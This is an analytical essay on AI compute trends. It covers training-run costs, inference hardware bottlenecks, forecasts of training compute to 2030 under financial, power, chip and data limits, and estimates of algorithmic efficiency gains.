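The costs of two actual training runs suggest slower growth. At the 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar from the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, training Grok 4 would have cost about $385 million. That is 84 times the rough estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, or growth of 2.4× a year. But the Grok 4 figure covers only chips, so the true growth was probably higher.

Companies' total spending on compute has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it is rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving users and running experiments, so they are only a loose check on the cost of a single training run.

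### Why FLOP/s misleads for running models

Peak speed is a reasonable guide to a chip's performance in training, where the chip processes many tokens at once. It predicts inference performance poorly, because a language model generates one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes. The chip reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. For one token:

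reading: 100 ÷ 4,000 = 0.025 seconds

arithmetic: 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 0.0001 seconds

When a chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling its FLOP/s would hardly make it faster. The operator can serve many users together because one reading of the parameters works for all of them, and about 250 users would keep the arithmetic units busy. But each conversation needs its own cache, a store of intermediate results from the text so far. If the chip has 140 gigabytes of memory and each cache takes 2 gigabytes, only 20 users fit alongside the parameters. The chip then spends 35 milliseconds reading memory for every 2 milliseconds of arithmetic.

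AI agents, which work through long tasks using tools such as web search, make the problem worse. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, says agents typically take long inputs, produce short outputs and reuse the same opening text at every turn. While an agent waits for a tool, its cache can sit unused in the chip's memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that a chip can therefore run out of memory while both its arithmetic units and its memory connections are underused. The next bottleneck is communication between chips, because large models are spread across many of them.

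Memory used to improve more slowly than computing speed. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) doubled about every 4 years. At those rates, computing speed grows 20-fold in a decade and memory less than sixfold, so FLOP/s would overstate progress in inference.

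Recently, computing speed per dollar has instead understated progress. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) combined that index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6×, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6×. Both totals include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures price. But both reflect the same purchases, which suggests that a dollar's capacity to run agents grew about 1.8 times as much as its computing speed. The comparison covers only one year, during a shift to systems with much better links between chips.

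Direct tests show even larger gains. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack. The news site Forkast reports that it ran about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, an H100 with more memory, in Artificial Analysis's AgentPerf test. In the most favourable cases, the research firm SemiAnalysis measured a 65-fold advantage over the H100 when both systems used 8-bit numbers, and a 100-fold advantage when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. Based on specifications alone, the GB300 has only 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

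Software accounts for some of this. According to the news site The Decoder, Nvidia says it got 2.7 times as much output from the same GB300 system after six months of software work. A comparison between a new chip and an old one can therefore change within months because of software alone.

### Ways to forecast hardware

The simplest forecast extends the past trend. Carey's two rates, tenfold every 4 years or every 12, imply that price-performance would improve between 5.6-fold and 178-fold in nine years. The actual gain from the P100 to the GB300, over about nine years, was 37-fold. This is close to the range's geometric mean of 32, but the range is too wide to help much with planning. The comparison is also inexact because AI Impacts tracked the cheapest hardware and Nvidia's top chips are expensive. The slower rate was probably too pessimistic because it was based on 32-bit arithmetic,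 just before matrix units became common.

A learning curve ties cost to experience instead of time. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage:

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)

New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, or 1.3 doublings a year. If cumulative production grew at that rate while price-performance improved 1.49× a year, each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of computing by about 26%. A learning curve based on that figure gives the same forecast as a straight-line extrapolation of price-performance as long as production keeps growing 2.5× a year. If growth slowed to 1.5× a year, price-performance would improve only 19% a year under the learning curve, but still 49% under the straight-line extrapolation.

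Learning curves are hard to test on AI chips because Epoch AI's sales data before 2023 are sparse. It is also unclear how much higher production lowers costs, since lower costs also lead companies to buy more computing. And when production is measured in computing capacity, part of the improvement in chips counts as both higher production and lower cost.

Other forecasts start from physical limits. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become about 330,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, so reaching it would take around 50 years. The limit is too distant to help with a five-year forecast, and engineers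 will probably run into problems with heat and manufacturing long before that.

Nearer limits have ended hardware trends before. Processor speed on a single task once grew 52% a year, which would multiply it 66-fold in a decade, but by 2018 it was growing 3% a year, which would raise it by only a third. Growth slowed partly because shrinking transistors no longer reduced their power use enough to keep chips cool at higher speeds. Chip makers responded by running many operations in parallel and building specialised hardware, so operations per dollar kept rising.

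## How long can training compute keep growing?

Training compute has grown faster than hardware prices have fallen, so each record training run tends to cost more than the last. In 2018 Carey estimated when the largest experiments would become too expensive for anyone to fund if their compute kept growing tenfold a year, the rate OpenAI had just reported. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before it, at about $10 million. Hardware prices were falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

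Carey took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one experiment, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. If the trend continued, an experiment would cost that much in 3.5 to 4.5 years. His limit for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of national output, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach that limit in 5 to 6 years. Even hardware 1,000 times cheaper than expected would add only 3 or 4 years, so the trend had to end within about a decade.

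Carey's formula mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold rise as 0.97 tenfold rises per year. With this corrected, the cost reaches $200 billion in 4.5 to 5.5 years. If AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, as some estimates suggest, the dates move by less than another year. Because costs rise so fast, errors in the starting cost or the spending limit change the dates only slightly.

Carey was right that the pace was unaffordable, but growth slowed long before companies ran out of money. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. Budgets later rose to around $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but that is still only a fortieth of Carey's limit for companies.

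The same calculation works for today's slower trend, in which training costs rise 3.5× a year:

years from $500 million to $20 billion = ln(40) ÷ ln(3.5) ≈ 2.9

Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, a run would cost $20 billion by mid-2028 and $200 billion by spring 2030.

### CSET's version

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling in training compute and priced it at what Google charged for its chips. On that trend, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

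They also estimated that by December 2025, training a single model on the trend would take every AI chip in every data centre three years. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, that date would move by only one year. They were also concerned about coordinating the chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so chips had to keep exchanging results during training, and some experts doubted that developers could spread the work over many more of them.

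Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend of training compute growing more than 10× a year would break within two to three years, and might already have broken. That left slower growth of 4× or 5× a year possible. They expected developers to rely less on increasing compute, but developers kept scaling up at the slower rate. The report's own figures left room for this. By its estimates, a model with 100 trillion parameters would have needed 83,000 GPUs for a year, at a cost of over $2 billion. That is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to what Grok 4 used three and a half years later for about a quarter of the price.

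### Money

Carey's limit of $20 billion no longer looks like the most a company could spend. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though this covers research and serving users as well as training runs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not meet demand. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is more than Carey's 1%, but it covers the whole industry rather than one experiment.

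The cloud companies can't keep increasing spending at this pace for long out of current income. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and in June Epoch AI expected it to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

So far, lenders have been willing to finance this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that promise, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. The article concludes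 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

The Information disagrees and calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. The Anthropic loans are good evidence that lenders were confident in early 2026, but weaker evidence of how they would act in a bad year, because they were counting on rapid revenue growth and on guarantees from suppliers that profit from the same boom. Revenue has justified their confidence so far. OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

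### Electricity and building time

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need in 2030. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

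27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

The largest data centres now draw about one gigawatt. The highest power draw at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 5.6 gigawatts in early 2029. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. It has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year, which is still slower than the 5× annual growth in training compute. To stay on that trend, developers will have to train models for longer, use more of each site, or link several sites.

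A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so current construction sites already show much of what will be possible in 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2, the largest today. Running at a third of its peak 8-bit speed, Hyperion could complete about 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. If training compute grows 4× to 5× a year from Grok 4, a training run on that trend would use 4.5 to 9.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by late 2028. Hyperion alone could therefore keep training compute near its trend until then, if Meta used the whole site for one training run.

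### Chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An earlier estimate of 3.3× a year is for total capacity since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, was the scarcest component in AI chips until early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory became the bottleneck. The article forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix.

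The supply of advanced processors leaves more room for growth. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor output in 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more. But if their use doubled every year, it would reach 96% of that output in three years, and a new factory takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

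### Training data

Training data doesn't need to grow as fast as compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if developers increase parameters and tokens in proportion, 100 times more compute requires only 10 times more data. If compute grows 5× a year, data must grow about 2.2× a year.

Estimates of how much data exists vary widely. Bengio and colleagues put high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, which the largest training sets are already approaching. Epoch AI expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. It also counted lower-quality web text, repeated passes over the same text, and images, audio and video. A video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, so the upper figure depends on developers learning to get much more out of video than they do now.

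Developers can also have models generate training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, but in fields where answers are hard to check, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

### The length of a run

Developers have little reason to keep making runs 1.4× longer each year. To finish by a given date, a longer run must start earlier, with worse chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

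L × g^(−L)

A training run that must end by a given date gets the most effective compute when its length in years is L = 1 ÷ ln(g), where g is the combined yearly improvement in algorithms and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×, so g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved only 2× a year, the best length would be about a year.

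On current trends, training runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. The largest run in mid-2030 would use just over a third of the compute it would otherwise have used. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that would put more pressure on chip supply.

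### One run's share of the supply

If the largest runs grow 5× a year and new computing capacity grows 2.5×, the share of new capacity that the largest run uses doubles every year. A share of 1% would become 32% in five years and pass 100% in the seventh year.

Training a single model still uses a small share of the AI computing capacity that companies add each year. At a third of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10²² operations a year, so training Grok 4 was equivalent to running about 50,000 H100s for a year. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled that year, so about 13 million were new, and training Grok 4 used about 0.4% of what the new chips could do in a year. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 13% in 2030 and 100%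 in about 2033.

No single company has all of the world's AI compute. Training Grok 4 took as much compute as xAI's entire Colossus 1 site, as it stood in early 2025, could supply in three months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 11% of the H100 equivalents in operation worldwide. That year it used roughly half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

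Only a minority of research compute goes into final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. These are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably higher.

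Combining the figures for OpenAI gives

11% of world compute × 50% for research × 10% for final runs ≈ 0.5%

This is close to the 0.4% for Grok 4. Final runs therefore take about 5% of OpenAI's compute, and their share could grow at most 20-fold, even if the company stopped serving users and doing experiments. If its total compute grew 2.5× a year and the compute for its final runs grew 5×, the runs would take all of it in just over four years.

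OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continued for both companies and the world, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

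### Forecasts to 2030

The best-known case for continued growth is Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
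| Delays in passing data through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The analysis concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit on going further. It considered technical feasibility, assuming that one company could get 10% to 40% of the available power and chips. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

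Bengio and colleagues write that if training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it will be about 3,000 times higher by 2030. Elsewhere they write that it could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Starting from Grok 4, a 3,000-fold increase means a training run of about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Under Epoch AI's efficiency assumptions, that run would need more than 40 gigawatts, far above the 4 to 16 gigawatts that the *International AI Safety Report* itself projects for the largest runs. A 125-fold increase works out at 2.6× a year, almost exactly the growth in new AI chips.

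The forecasts differ mainly in what they expect training runs to keep pace with. The table starts from Grok 4.

| Runs grow as fast as | Per year | Largest run, end of 2027 (FLOP) | Largest run, mid-2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute since 2020 | 5× | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| The largest single data centre | 3.3× | 1 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
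| New AI chips worldwide | 2.5× | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Growth could also slow for economic reasons before it reaches any physical limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will pay for one step, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and only then pay for the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so each wait is longer than the last. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep up the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Without one, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. OpenAI's plans already point to some slowing. It expects its data centres to draw at least about ten gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If they draw 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5× a year, down from 3×.

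Companies may also choose smaller runs. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because new methods of post-training, the stage after pre-training, gave the same performance with about a tenth as much pre-training. Post-training had used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so expanding it at first took little extra compute. But at one estimated growth rate, tenfold every four months, post-training would use as much compute as pre-training after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start rising again.

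Hardware shouldn't limit the size of the largest training run by the end of 2027. In nine months of 8-bit training, Colossus 2 could complete about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for every row of the table except the first. If the largest run is still near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, companies probably preferred to use their chips for research and customers, or lacked suitable data. Developers may not disclose the size of their runs, but outsiders can follow chip sales, capital spending and construction. An early slowdown would look more likely if capital spending levelled off in 2027 or gigawatt sites started taking three years to build instead of two, and less likely if capital spending kept growing by 70% a year.

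## How fast does the compute needed for a fixed result fall?

If growth in training compute slows, AI progress will depend more on algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers infer efficiency gains by comparing models, because they can't count them directly as they can FLOP. Their central estimates range from less than 2× to about 60× a year.

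### Retraining newer networks to AlexNet's level

Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed and measured how its cost fell. They defined AlexNet's level as 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, trained newer networks from public code, and counted the compute each one used up to the point where it reached that level. Every network used the same images, so only the number of passes and the operations per image affect the comparison. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion:

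(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

Efficiency rose 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over the same period. Epoch AI found that chips have improved 1.32× a year since the early 2010s, and at that rate hardware contributed only about 7×.

The table shows the networks that set records for efficiency, compared with AlexNet.

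| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per image | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more operations per image than AlexNet, but it learned quickly enough to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less total compute. VGG-11, also newer than AlexNet, used about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, though its final accuracy was higher.

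The 44× figure depends on small choices. It would have been 30× if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes, when the network had already reached 78.8%. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) fall smoothly during training instead of in sudden steps, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Over seven years, though, even a fourfold error would only lengthen the doubling time from 16 months to about two years.

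They list four main limitations:

- They had few measurements, all on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress. Other tasks may have improved at different rates.
- The 44× leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself represented. Such advances can be large: by their guess, matching AlphaGo by scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing network, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.
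- They counted only the final training run. Some new methods save effort by making networks easier to tune, while others, such as the automated design search behind EfficientNet, add costs before the final run.
- They did not forecast whether the trend would continue.

### Why the shortest comparisons look fastest

Hernandez and Brown made similar comparisons in translation, Go and Dota 2. The last two columns convert each gain to a common scale.

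| Comparison | Gain | Period | Doubling time | Gain per year at that pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet: AlexNet to EfficientNet | 44× | 7 years | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Translation: sequence-to-sequence network to Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months | 3.9× |
| Go: AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five to a retrained version | 5× | 3 months | 1.3 months | 625× |

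Progress appears faster when measured over shorter periods, and the Dota result shows why. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, and OpenAI had to keep adapting the program. The retrained version, Rerun, started from scratch on the final version of the game. Some of the fivefold reduction in compute therefore came from not repeating those adaptations, a gain a team can make only once.

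The same thing probably happens after many breakthroughs. The first team to reach a result doesn't know which methods will work or how much compute it needs. Anyone who repeats the result knows it is possible and can remove the obvious waste. A comparison that ends soon afterwards includes these easy savings but not the slower progress that may follow. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota gains each came mostly from one research group over a short time, so they are a different kind of gain from those in image recognition and translation. They calculate that Go would need only another threefold gain over the next five years to keep up with ImageNet's pace.

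Annualizing gains over short periods also magnifies small errors in dates. OpenAI's summary dates Rerun three months after OpenAI Five, but the full paper gives two months. That changes the annual rate implied by the same fivefold gain from 625× to 15,625×. Averaging the four annual rates would be no more useful, because the arithmetic mean is about 160× and the geometric mean is about 14×. Dota accounts for most of the difference.

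The rate also depends on the chosen level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. An old design can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. Nearly all of the variation comes from the highest scores, which only the newest models had reached. At lower levels, Hernandez and Brown also found little variation, with a halving time of 17 months for the accuracy of ResNet-50, a version of the 2015 contest winner, almost the same as for AlexNet's.

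### Fitting one formula to many models

With statistical methods, researchers don't have to choose a single threshold. They estimate how much of the improvement more compute and data should have produced, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. The remainder also includes the effects of anything the researchers didn't measure.

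Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred ImageNet models. Accuracy depends on two quantities, one for compute and one for data, and the compute part is

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C. Each year of better methods adds 0.159, which is equivalent to doubling the compute every 0.67 years, or 8 months. Averaging over many resampled versions of the data gave 9 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside that interval, so the results don't conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu still expected the true doubling time to be shorter than 16 months, partly because AlexNet's level is an easy target and partly because retraining an old network with modern software makes it look more efficient than it was.

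For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to a standard scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ (N × e^(a × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × t))^β

L is again the loss and E its floor, while N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The term with A is the error from limited model size, and the term with B is the error from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink with scale. The new time terms mean that after t years of progress, a model performs as if it had e^(a × t) times as many parameters and e^(b × t) times as much data.

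Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. If effective parameters and effective data grow at continuous annual rates a and b, effective compute grows at a + b and doubles every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

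The researchers fitted this to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or grew 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The ten best versions together gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study, which is close to the preferred version's range and leaves out the uncertainty over which formula to use.

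If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, so the 22,000-fold figure is a prediction about training runs that never happened.

Epoch AI credits better algorithms with less than half of the improvement in both image recognition and language models, even though they quickly reduced the compute needed for a fixed result. On ImageNet, it credits about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. For language models, it credits 60–95% to larger models and more data, and only 5–40% to algorithms, because compute grew even faster than efficiency.

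### Estimates from benchmark scores

Newer studies use scores on many benchmarks, which include skills that models learn after pre-training. In their 2025 work on joining benchmarks into one scale, Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + quality of methods

They needed k, the capability that tenfold more compute adds when methods stay the same. They estimated it from families of models whose members share similar methods, and everything else depends on the result. Suppose capability rises 0.55 units a year, their figure for the best models, and training compute grows 5× a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. The yearly efficiency gain, in orders of magnitude, is then 0.55 ÷ k − 0.70:

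| Assumed value of k | Efficiency gain per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 4.7× |
| 0.3 | 14× |
| 0.2 | 112× |

These values of k are illustrative, but they show that a modest error in k can change the answer more than twentyfold. The main analysis estimated k from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama, and gave 6× a year. Intervals for different model families ranged from 2× to 50×.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, preferred a simpler method. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. The median rate of decline was 16× a year. The average, weighted by his own judgment of each line's reliability, was about 60× a year. The rates ranged from 2× for a score of 50 to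 30,000× for a score of 45.

The 30,000× figure illustrates the problem with short comparisons. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. The two companies already had different methods and Grok 3 happened to come out first, so the difference doesn't mean that methods improved tenfold that week. One critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both trained with unusually large amounts of compute, accounted for the results. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, which makes the median the better figure to use.

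Scher measured what he calls "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute developers need to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how much further the best developers could get with a given amount of compute. Scher expected catch-up progress of 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic's forecast for the same test implied about 13×, so they disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

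*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a much lower figure, about 3.5× a year, inferred from METR's time horizons by fitting a model to past growth. In the model, a time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as laboratories use more compute for experiments.

### What falling prices show

The price of running a model is indirect evidence about efficiency, and it is easier to observe than training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of getting a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to late 2025. For the cheapest models at each level, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

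Other analysts have reported much faster declines, often because they looked at the price per token. Scher's weighted average for price per token fell by a factor of 82 a year, and OpenAI has called 40× a reasonable estimate. Price per token overstates the savings from reasoning models, which write many more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens, a task costs half as much. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used on the whole test.

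Part of the price decline also comes from competition and cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, the estimate uses only open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers have little room to charge more than the computation costs. Dividing by the improvement in hardware prices then leaves a decline of about 3× a year.

The rate of decline depends on the level of performance here too. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The data for programming were too sparse to show that prices fell.

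This 3× refers to the efficiency of running models, which need not improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training them. A developer can reach the same performance by training a smaller model for longer, which takes more compute to train but less to run. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates for both on ImageNet, where the operations needed to run a network at AlexNet's level halved every 15 months. Their result is for image classifiers, so it is weak evidence that the two rates still match for language models.

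### Why the estimates differ

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, reviewed the evidence. His best guess was that the compute needed for a fixed result falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The guess covers all training, including post-training, and he said it might change from day to day. The table compares it with the estimates from 2025.

| Source | Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
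| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability that compute doesn't explain | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models at each level | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models at each level | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Model of time horizons | 3.5× | 2–40× |
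| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices of open-weight models, less hardware gains | about 3× (running models) | 1.7–31× by score, for all models, before removing hardware gains |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgment from the other evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others show how results varied between levels or families of models.

Much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Each model needs a release date, a benchmark score and an estimate of training compute, which companies often keep secret. Leaving out a model can distort the trend. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier with less compute, but it has no reliable compute estimate, so Scher's line probably starts too high and falls too steeply. Adding models with doubtful estimates can distort the trend even more. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance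 and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

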